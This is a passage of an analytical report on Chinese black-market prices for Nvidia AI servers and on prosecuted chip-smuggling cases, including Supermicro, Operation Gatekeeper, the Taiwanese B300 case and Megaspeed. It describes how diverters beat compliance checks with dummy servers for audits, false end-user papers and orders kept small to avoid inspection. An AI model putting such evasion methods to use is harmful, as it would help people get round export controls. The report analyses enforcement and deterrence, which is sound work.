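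Some offers could be biased in the other direction. A swindler seeking a deposit has reason to quote below the market price, because a bargain attracts victims, while an honest dealer with one server to sell can ask a very high price and wait for a buyer. Averaging such quotes would not produce the price of a real sale, and nobody has published enough of them to attempt an average.

Reporters also tend to quote the top of a price range. Ferreira gives $3.4 million as a maximum. The A100 price of 600,000 yuan is also a maximum, while the 200,000 yuan for late 2025 is a typical price, so the tripling of A100 prices compares an ordinary deal with an expensive one. For April 2026, Reuters reported 7 million yuan, the top of the 5.5 to 7 million yuan range that Caijing's sources remembered. At 5.5 million yuan, the premium was 46%, a little over half the premium usually quoted for that month.

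The 2025 quotes deserve more trust. Distributors advertised B200 servers that year on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese social media platforms. According to Notebookcheck, they arranged on-site tests before buyers collected the hardware. One intermediary compared the trade to a seafood market. Sellers cannot charge much more than the going rate when buyers can inspect the goods and go to a competitor. One distributor, Gate of the Era, had sold several hundred systems for almost $400 million, according to DIGITIMES. At the July prices, that sum would buy 820 to 950 servers, which is reasonably consistent with the reported sales.

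A few documents and payments provide a closer check on resellers' asking prices. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers from December 2025, cites a regulatory filing by Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, a company in Hubei province. The filing covers a project to install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms operator China Unicom. The project's budget was 307 million yuan, or 2.4 million yuan ($340,000) per server, close to the $330,000 that resellers were asking three months later. The budget presumably also covers networking and installation, which would put the servers themselves below the resellers' price. It is also only planned spending, which can differ from what the company ends up paying.

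In the other case, James Luo, a trader in Shenzhen, told the Wall Street Journal that he received an order for a dozen Blackwell servers in January 2025. According to Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper that relays the story, the buyer put about $3 million in escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery. That is $250,000 a server, less than half the price of a B200 server that May. The payment was most likely a first instalment, in which case it proves that the demand was real but doesn't show the full price.

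### What the quotes cover

Two offers for "a B300" can refer to different goods. Downing's headline gives $2.8 million as the price of a B300 "rack". In a data centre, a rack is a cabinet that can hold several servers, but Notebookcheck uses the word for a single eight-chip system, and the other autumn prices suggest that Downing does too. In one version of Udinmwen's headline, the $2.8 million is a "markup", which would put the full price above $3.3 million. But Caijing had collected quotes of $2.5 million a month earlier, so it is much more likely that $2.8 million was the whole price.

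Even servers with the same eight accelerators differ in their ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards. These parts became a larger share of the cost in 2026, when memory prices rose steeply, and a seller can leave some of them out to make a quote look lower. Some chips have also been used before. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the written version of a video investigation, reports on visits to independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards and fit cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. The shops do this work well, but a buyer who mistakes a rebuilt card for a new one overpays. This risk is greater for A100s and single cards than for the B300, which had been on the market for little more than a year by November 2026.

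The choice of American price affects the premium even more. The table compares the June price with the DGX's $400,000, which TechSpot also gives. Against the $550,000 from Reuters' sources, the June premium falls from about 190% to 113%. The jump in the table between April and June is therefore partly due to a change in the American price used for comparison.

The 50% premium on the B200 in July 2025 has the same weakness. It implies that an American buyer paid only about $300,000 for a B200 server, roughly Nvidia's official price for the slower H100 server a year earlier. If the American price was nearer $400,000, the premium was between 5% and 23%. The 50% premium on the H200 is measured against the price Nvidia set for China, $220,000 for eight chips. That price is so low that an American customer may well have paid more. If a comparable server cost $300,000 in the United States, the premium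 was 10%.

Official prices can also be too low a baseline for comparison during a shortage. Tom's Hardware notes that H100 servers set price records everywhere in 2023 because supply was so tight. An American company that wanted a server immediately could not count on getting it at Nvidia's official price, so the true price gap between China and the United States was probably smaller than 50%.

Tax alone might account for the whole premium in late 2025, when a B300 server cost 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. If the Chinese price included 13% value-added tax, the seller kept 3.54 million yuan, or about $500,000. That would leave smugglers nothing for costs or profit, so at least one of these figures or assumptions must be wrong. They may have bought below the normal price, for instance through bulk discounts, or sold without declaring the tax. If the US price is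 instead taken to be that of the $400,000 DGX, they would have a margin of about 25% after tax. The premium was small, but whether it was nearer 0% or 40% cannot be determined from press reports.

Such corrections matter much less by November 2026. Removing 13% tax from the reported price of $3.4 million leaves $3 million, still five times an American price of $600,000. It is unclear whether anyone paid the reported price that month.

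Delivery time also complicates the November comparison. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that new orders for B300s took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Someone who buys from stock in Shenzhen avoids that wait of six to nine months, so some of the premium could be a payment for speed. But buyers outside China could also avoid the wait. People in the market told CNBC that, after the remote-access rule took effect, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply at the end of the month. With so many machines available immediately elsewhere, faster delivery explains little of the fivefold price. The oversupply may also have pushed the American price below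 $500,000, which would make the real premium larger than the table shows.

Currency conversion adds smaller errors. In his article, James converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one sentence and $67,000 in another, but at a rate of 6.83 it comes to $88,000. The yuan also gained about 4% against the dollar between late 2025 and April 2026, so a server whose yuan price stayed the same would have cost about 4% more in dollars. Yuan prices are therefore the safer guide to changes over time.

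Lost warranties also matter, though sellers partly make up for them. DIGITIMES reports that vendors of B200 servers offered testing and their own after-sales support. A quote that includes a year of repairs by a Shenzhen workshop is not fully comparable with a quote for the server alone.

### Rents as a check

Rents can be used to check reported hardware prices, because a company that rents out servers will pay no more for one than it expects to earn from it. Rents are also easier to observe, since cloud companies quote them to many customers, and customers can see whether a rented chip works without paying a deposit.

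In April 2026 the rent for a B300 server in China had risen to as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Pan and colleagues. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need 37 months of this rent to recover the price:

7,000,000 ÷ 190,000 ≈ 36.8 months

That calculation assumes the server is rented every month and has no other expenses. Electricity adds little, since the server draws about 14 kilowatts and would use around 6,000 yuan of power a month at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Empty months, financing and repairs without Nvidia's help matter more. An owner who had bought the same server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 would need only 21 months of rent to recover the price.

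At about 730 hours a month, 190,000 yuan for an eight-chip server comes to 32.5 yuan, or $4.76, per chip per hour. Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity, keeps an index of B300 rents, which rose steadily from $4.55 in November 2025 until the following autumn, when it fell from $7.72 to $7.19. The Chinese rent in April was therefore probably lower than rents abroad, although one-year contracts usually cost less per hour than short rentals, and the two figures may not cover the same terms.

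In 2024, the Financial Times had also found lower rents in China despite higher hardware prices. Small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 at small American ones. James attributes the discount to abundant smuggled supply. The rental market also includes chips that Chinese firms bought lawfully before the ban, when, according to TechPowerUp, ByteDance had stocked up on A100-generation hardware. Rents depend on this whole stock of chips, whereas black-market prices depend on the few for sale in a given week. In 2024 a buyer could face a premium of 25% to 50% on a new H100 server even though computing power in general was not scarce in China.

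That had changed by June 2026, when a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. Hardware prices and rents are independent measures, and both indicate that computing power in China became scarcer in the first half of 2026, which is better evidence than any single server quote.

By the autumn, reported purchase prices and rents were no longer consistent. At $7.19 per chip per hour, a fully rented B300 server brings in about $42,000 a month. An American owner who paid $550,000 recovers the price in 13 months. A buyer in Shenzhen who paid between $3 million and $3.4 million would need 71 to 81 months at the same rent, and few owners can expect an AI chip to earn top rents for that long. To restore April's payback time of 37 months, the rent in China would have to be $14 to $16 per chip per hour, about twice the level abroad. Chinese B300 rents rose by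 less than 10% in late November.

Rents for the B200 also rose. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks the market. Spot rents were 28% higher in November 2026 than in May, while prices rose 22% on 12-month contracts and only 14% on 24-month contracts. Customers who commit for two years evidently do not expect the shortage to last. Silicon Data's index is not specific to China, where the asking price of a B300 server almost tripled in roughly the same period.

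One explanation is that Shenzhen has almost no stock left and hardly anyone buys at $3 million. Another is that buyers want the servers for their own use. A company whose chatbot is running out of capacity may lose more by turning users away than by overpaying for a server, and a state laboratory may be unable to send its data to a rented machine.

Buyers might also count on reselling the server. Payback calculations assume the hardware ends up worthless, but A100 servers tripled in price when the chip was more than five years old. A buyer who pays $3.4 million and collects $42,000 a month in rent has earned about $500,000 after a year, and breaks even if the server then sells for $2.9 million. A 15% price fall would therefore cancel the year's rent, and the price of a B200 server fell by at least an eighth between mid-May and July 2025.

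## Prosecuted cases: profits, penalties and the chance of being caught

Dealers who quote a price rarely reveal what they paid, who financed the purchase or how many shipments they lost. Court papers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore contain some of these details. Most are prosecutors' allegations from indictments and criminal complaints, and a few are admissions from guilty pleas. None of the cases below is known to have reached a jury verdict.

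### The American and Singaporean cases

The largest case concerns Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", ordered servers as if for its own use and received them through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

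Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 to $400,000 per server, that is about 1,300 to 1,700 machines in a few weeks. Prosecutors give no figure for the rest of the two years, so the total diverted could be anywhere from $510 million to $2.5 billion. News reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled.

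Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the case against the other two. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court.

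Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 as part of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Texas. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the orders from court documents. Hsu bought 60 H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million by claiming the user was American. The boards flew from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong with little trouble. He then ordered another 300 boards for $55.6 million, but in February 2025 BIS agents in Atlanta detained the first 32.

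Hsu switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In May someone tipped off the authorities about a warehouse in New Jersey, and agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers believed the chips had been stolen, so they paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong ran the relabelling and that Benlin Yuan organised an inspection of the chips before the ransom payment. Both have pleaded not guilty.

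The Florida case is much smaller. Hon Ning Ho and three others allegedly bought chips and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a property company that never sold any property. One of the four, Brian Raymond, owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products, according to Fortune (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four exports. Two delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

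In California, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Agents arrested them in August 2025. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reports that their company, ALX Solutions, submitted a $28.4 million invoice to Supermicro in 2023 on behalf of a customer in Singapore, but an American official did not find the customer at the stated address.

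Agents arrested another Californian, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official said Lui had sold them to the Chinese government, which would make this one of the few cases in which the state is the named customer. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024.

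Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers on a similar scale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. The supplier never delivered the order.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. They allegedly lied to Dell and Supermicro about who would use the machines, which then went to Malaysia. Prosecutors relied on fraud law because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A reseller who told its supplier the truth about a Chinese buyer could not be charged on these grounds.

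### The Taiwanese indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges of breach of trust and forgery over 130 B300 servers. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) covers eight defendants in the main case, while Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) counts nine, apparently because it includes a man from a related case about false invoices.

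Everything in this account is an allegation. Flying Tiger Technology, a company that sells servers, obtained a place on Nvidia's list of approved customers. Supermicro agreed to sell it 130 servers, and they left its hands in three transactions:

| Transaction | Servers | Reached China | Seized in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 130 | 74 | 56 |

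Fifty of the 74 servers travelled through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong.

The authorities seized 43% of the servers overall, but the group lost none of its first 66 and 88% of its last 64, so the overall figure does not measure each shipment's chance of failing. If investigators had acted after the third batch left Taiwan, they would have seized none. The main danger to the group was a single discovery that would end the business, and the share of goods it lost depended on how much stock it held that day.

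Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger, a man surnamed Chen who is still at large, made more than $21.2 million in "illicit proceeds" from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. "Proceeds" could mean revenue or profit, but the sum is too small to be the full sale price. A B300 server cost $500,000 to $550,000 in the United States, and nobody had reason to sell one in China for about half that.

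If the $286,000 is profit, the servers sold for roughly $790,000 to $840,000 each, around the bottom of the $0.8 to $1 million range for April 2026. The late-2025 price of $565,000 would have left a margin of only $15,000 to $65,000. The group allegedly planned the exports in July 2025, and in July 2026 Taiwan detained the Nvidia manager involved. So either most of the sales took place in 2026, or Chinese buyers were paying more than the quoted prices in late 2025.

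Chen's proceeds might also be only one person's share. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) cites a price in China of around $1 million a server. At that price, the margin over the purchase cost would have been $450,000 to $500,000 a server, and Chen would have kept about 60% of it. The rest would have paid for freight and other people's cooperation. A Supermicro sales manager allegedly agreed to share the proceeds with a colleague, and false invoices took about NT$39 million (roughly $1.2 million) from Albatron, the distributor that handled the sale.

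The seizure may have wiped out this profit. At $500,000 to $550,000 each, the 56 lost servers were worth $28 million to $31 million, more than Chen's $21.2 million profit. If the group had paid for them and never got them back, it lost $7 million to $10 million overall. The 43% loss is close to the 45% break-even rate at April's top price. But if Chinese customers had paid in advance, they bore the loss and Chen kept his profit. Flying Tiger may well have depended on buyers' money, since it had to replace its first customer when that customer could not pay.

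### Who pays when a shipment is lost

In the Gatekeeper case, Hsu put little or none of his own money at risk. The US attorney in Houston told reporters that Hao Global "was a shell company that had virtually no assets" (KEDT 2025). More than $50 million from China financed the purchases. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit.

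The formula for a smuggler's profit assumes that the same person loses the goods and faces prison. In Gatekeeper, the Chinese buyers stood to lose the goods, while the people in the United States faced prosecution. This helps explain why Hsu carried on after the detention in Atlanta, since he still had customers willing to pay for another attempt. It also explains why someone linked to Fortune Global offered a ransom. A buyer who uses several brokers can spread the losses among them, so seizing one broker's stock may not make the buyer give up.

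The documents contain little information about what each participant earned. Lenovo's prices were equivalent to $22,500 to $23,200 a chip, which was ordinary at the time, so the profit had to come from the premium in China. At the 2024 premium of 25% to 40% on H100 servers, the first order of $10.8 million would have made a profit of $2.7 million to $4.3 million, before freight and fees for intermediaries in several countries.

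The Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China. They delivered 400 A100s, which would normally have cost about $4 million at roughly $10,000 each, so most of the money probably went to buying hardware rather than to profit.

For the Supermicro servers, the possible margin is far larger. B200 servers sold in China in May 2025 for 40% to 85% more than in the United States, depending on which American price is right. On $510 million of hardware, that would be about $200 million to $430 million, although some of the servers contained older chips and the prosecutors do not break down the $510 million. They describe the aim as driving sales, so an insider such as Liaw may have benefited mainly from his company's growth. An insider with that motive needs little or none of the black-market margin and can therefore supply smugglers cheaply.

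Brokers may also earn less than the premium suggests. In a draft pitch from March 2024, Kelly allegedly called the trade "lucrative", with millions in profit per order, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). If he meant orders like the $170 million one, a $5 million profit would be only about 3%. He was also trying to attract partners and had completed neither of the two large purchases in the case.

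### How company checks failed

Suppliers have more opportunities than customs officers to stop a diversion, because they can refuse to sell. Nvidia and Supermicro require buyers of B300 servers to be on an approved list, document who will use the machines and promise not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site.

In Taiwan, the people responsible for the inspection were allegedly part of the scheme. According to The Next Web, the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee showed a data centre to colleagues who did not know about the scheme, without telling them that Flying Tiger had rented too little space there for its order. The site also lacked the 1.8 megawatts needed to run 130 servers at about 14 kilowatts each. An inspector without a stake in the sale could have asked to see the power contract. Nvidia has since removed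 more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1. They put shipments on hold and began audits as its purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a 2026 summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted, while Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. The group filled a warehouse with dummy servers for an audit in August 2025, and allegedly reused some of them when a Commerce Department officer came in December.

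Such deception costs little compared with the value of the goods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, most likely this one. If a dummy cost $2,000 to make, all 2,107 would cost about $4.2 million, less than 1% of the $510 million diverted in the spring. An inspector who only counts boxes or reads serial numbers therefore adds very little to the smuggler's costs, whereas an inspection that included switching the machines on would be much harder to fool.

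Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an internal inquiry in 2024 also found no sign of diversion in the 11 export transactions it examined, although the alleged scheme was already under way. A second inquiry, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the smuggling or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. The finding about customers is compatible with the indictment, because Company-1 was the formal customer and prosecutors do not describe it as banned. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, calls Supermicro a victim and says the defendants deceived its compliance team.

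A smuggler does not always need an insider's help. Hsu told Lenovo that an American company would use the hardware in his first order and a Thai company would use the hardware in his second, and Lenovo accepted both orders. Lenovo says he falsified his identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more thoroughly. A company with hardly any assets that orders $55.6 million worth of AI hardware is easy to notice.

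English, Kelly and Zheng had no known accomplice at their supplier. One company's compliance controls blocked their order for 750 servers, and a later attempt to buy 500 also failed. Checks can therefore stop large purchases when the people doing the checking are independent of the sale. How often this happens is unclear, because refused orders normally leave no public record.

### Penalties

The only known prison sentence in an American AI-chip smuggling case is a year and a day. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California gave it to a Chinese national on 12 June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips. The same prosecutors' office brought the ALX case, so the defendant may be Geng or Yang, but this is unconfirmed. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year. The extra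 day makes the defendant eligible, so the actual stay may be about ten months.

Each violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years, so the sentence was about 5% of that maximum. Maximums are a poor guide to actual sentences. Ho faces five export-control counts, three smuggling counts and ten money-laundering counts for a scheme that allegedly received $3.89 million. The maximums for those counts add up to 330 years, but he is not expected to get anything close to that.

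Other defendants could receive heavier sentences. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw, whose trial is set for March 2027, faces up to 20 years on the main charge. Hsu faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for export violations, but he agreed to cooperate and could receive less, according to Covering Katy News. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026, and the press does not seem to have reported the outcome. His plea could also lead to the loss of his American citizenship and deportation, according to CyberScoop.

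Taiwanese prosecutors want the five-year maximum for four of the nine defendants. Chen's proceeds show how weak that threat can be. Suppose he regards a year in prison as equivalent to losing $1 million, and conviction would also cost him the whole $21.2 million. He comes out ahead on average as long as

(1 − p) × 21.2 > p × 5

where p is the chance of conviction and the other figures are in millions of dollars. The two sides are equal at p = 81%. With a one-year sentence the figure rises to 95%, and with a 20-year sentence it falls to 51%. Most of the deterrence in the first two cases comes from losing the money. If Chen has moved it beyond the courts' reach, a five-year sentence does not outweigh $21.2 million at any p. Someone who valued freedom more highly or feared risk would need better odds, but the calculation illustrates why confiscation matters.

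Fines work only against offenders who have assets. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain, but a fine has little effect on an empty shell company. By contrast, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had illegally shipped to China. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures related to semiconductor technology for China. Applied Materials and the design-software company Cadence accounted for more than four-fifths of that total, and neither case involved AI servers.

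### Time from the first deal to the first arrest

| Case | Scale | First known deal | First arrest or charge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160m, exported or attempted | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | July 2025 (plan) | July 2026 | up to 12 months |
| Florida | 4 exports, 2 completed | October 2024 or later | November 2025 | up to 13 months |
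| Singapore | $390m | 2023 | February 2025 | 1–2 years |
| ALX Solutions | tens of millions of dollars | 2023 | August 2025 | about 2 years |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | $170m order, never filled | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Supermicro | $510m–2.5bn | October 2023 (start of scheme) | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Lui | over $300m | 2023 | October 2026 | about 3 years |

Charges came fastest in the three cases in which the authorities are known to have seized chips. In cases without a seizure, charges took longer, and smugglers had time to move far more hardware. Causation probably runs both ways, since a seizure provides evidence for an arrest, and an early investigation is more likely to find goods still in a warehouse.

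A delay of two or three years between sale and arrest also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent. A smuggler arrested in 2026 for a sale in 2023 has had the money for three years, and the buyer has had the chips for most of their useful life. Gerut quotes David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such investigations, as saying that most take years to develop.

BIS has limited resources for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That implies a staff of around 540 in early 2026, and they deal with far more than AI chips. The servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than the annual budget request. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million, and there are plans for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. But The Wire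 China also describes a steady loss of employees since the start of 2025, so some of the new hires will only replace experienced staff who left.

Using information from people close to the trade may be a cheaper way to find smugglers than adding inspections. The tip about the New Jersey warehouse led to the largest known American seizure of AI chips, and the informant received no reward, according to Grunewald. He supports a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Supermicro says its cooperation with investigators led to the arrest of two former employees in Taiwan.

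### What the cases leave out

By a rough estimate, the authorities intercepted about 9% by value of the smuggling that came to light in these cases. They seized roughly $85 million in total: more than $50 million in chips and cash in Gatekeeper, about $30 million in servers in Taiwan and a few million dollars' worth of hardware in Florida. At least $850 million worth allegedly got through: $510 million in the Supermicro case, $300 million in Lui's and about $40 million in Taiwan. The intercepted share would be only 3% if all of Company-1's purchases went to China, and including the hardware that got through in the other cases would lower both percentages slightly.

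The seizure rate for all smuggling is probably lower still. A seizure often starts the investigation that makes a case public, so known cases should overrepresent seizures. The overall rate could be higher only if officials often confiscate chips without prosecuting anyone. Either way, the figure is far below the April 2026 break-even rate of 45%.

These cases don't show how likely a smuggler is to be caught. Estimating that would require knowing how many escaped, and court papers cover only those who were caught. They also cover mainly people American prosecutors can reach. No one has charged Fortune Global or the Shenzhen company that appears to control it, and Chang and Chen remain at large. A broker who lives in China and never travels abroad faces a much smaller risk than Hsu did.

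The importance of insiders is hard to judge from these cases. Only the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases clearly involve manufacturers' employees, though the licensed distributor in Florida might also count as an insider. Yet the Supermicro case may account for most of the value. Prosecuted cases may exaggerate the role of insiders, because prosecutors could be more interested in a company's co-founder than in an unknown trader, and because large companies keep records that make a case easier to prove.

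On the other hand, an insider can lift a compliance hold or stage an audit, so schemes with inside help should last longer and be discovered less often. But insiders may not be essential, even for large volumes. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui used false paperwork to move $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. They have named no accomplice at a manufacturer. Grunewald believes that many smugglers are ordinary traders who notice how profitable GPUs are and take the opportunity.

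Nearly all the deals in these cases also date from 2023 to 2025, when a server in China usually cost less than twice the American price. Only the Taiwanese case is likely to extend into 2026. No public prosecution yet involves servers that sold for $2 million or $3 million. At those prices, a smuggler can earn as much from ten servers as Chen allegedly did from 74, and an order of ten is much easier to hide than one of 130.

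## Company and trade records on transshipment through Southeast Asia

In most prosecuted cases, the paperwork described an ordinary sale to a company in Southeast Asia. Such sales are common because cloud companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia buy AI chips to serve local and Chinese customers.

Trade through the region is also easy. Singapore charges no duty on most goods, and cargo can change ships or planes there without entering the local market. Servers in one police inquiry travelled to Malaysia in this way, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore’s Ministry of Home Affairs. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, exporters needed no American licence for Malaysia or Singapore, so shipments labelled for those countries left the United States with paperwork that looked valid.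 The licence requirements did not change until the rule of November 2026.

### How the chain divides the premium and the risk

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In a typical diversion, a manufacturer builds the server, a distributor may handle the invoice, a local company signs as the user and a freight firm moves the crates.

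Epoch AI's list of known deals includes a broker called Mike, who handled 4,800 chips with a manufacturer's price of about $180 million, which resold for $230 million. Another broker, Leslie Zhou, handled about 2,000 chips worth $50 million, which resold for $103 million. The difference, roughly $10,000 a chip for Mike and $26,500 for Zhou, had to pay everyone between the manufacturer and the Chinese customer.

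The manufacturer and the distributor normally earn their usual margin, because they sell at the ordinary price. A freight firm charges for transport and perhaps for repacking, and the local buyer and the brokers split the rest of the black-market premium. Suppose freight costs $5,000 a server and two brokers take $15,000 each. At the late-2025 premium of 13%, the gap on a $500,000 server was $65,000, so the local buyer would keep $30,000. At the top price of April 2026, the gap was $450,000 and the same fees would leave $415,000, although the brokers and the freight firm would surely ask for more. Each extra intermediary makes the route harder to trace, but a long chain is hard to sustain unless the premium is large.

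The risk is split among the parties to a deal. The local buyer signs the false statement about who will use the machines, so it is the most likely to face fraud charges. The Chinese customer may bear the cost of a seizure, as in Operation Gatekeeper. Distributors and freight firms can say they believed the paperwork, a defence with some force because criminal liability under US export law requires a wilful breach. When the work is well divided, very few people know both where the servers came from and where they are going.

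A large order can defeat this arrangement by triggering a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia. A broker who called himself William triggered one when he arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Smugglers can avoid an inspection by keeping orders small, or prepare for one by using a real cloud business that has data centres to show the inspectors.

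### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which has not been charged with any crime, has the most complete public record of any intermediary. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, founded it in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed grew out of the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games company. 7Road sold that subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang, according to Thairath Online.

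Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets listed in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. The Straits Times visited the company's Singapore office in October 2025 and found no sign of activity. This proves little about a business whose assets are in data centres elsewhere, but it shows that an importer of this size needs few staff.

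Four figures for the company's trade are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $4.6bn and 136,000 chips | Nvidia hardware imported into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 | Bloomberg: customs data |
| About 86,000 chips | Megaspeed-owned machines at its sites | By late 2025 | Bloomberg: Nvidia's catalogue |
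| More than $4.8bn | Purchases of Nvidia chips | "Past two years", as of November 2026 | Press reports |
| $13.3bn | 110 contracts and linked transactions | 2024 and 2025 | Reuters: internal records |

The $4.8 billion comes from Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) and fits the customs figure well. The $13.3 billion comes from records that Reuters reviewed and that AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes. The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) gives the number of contracts.

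According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the $13.3 billion total includes deposits, loans and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. It is therefore not the value of the chips that Megaspeed bought. One server can be counted when Megaspeed orders it, again when a customer pays a deposit for it and a third time when the customer leases it. The total also includes about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

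The same records help explain how Megaspeed, founded in 2023, could afford billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, placed billions of dollars in refundable deposits with it. Chinese money also financed the Gatekeeper purchases, but these deposits are consistent with renting as well as smuggling. A large tenant often helps pay for the data centre it will use, and Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites.

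### The missing 50,000 chips

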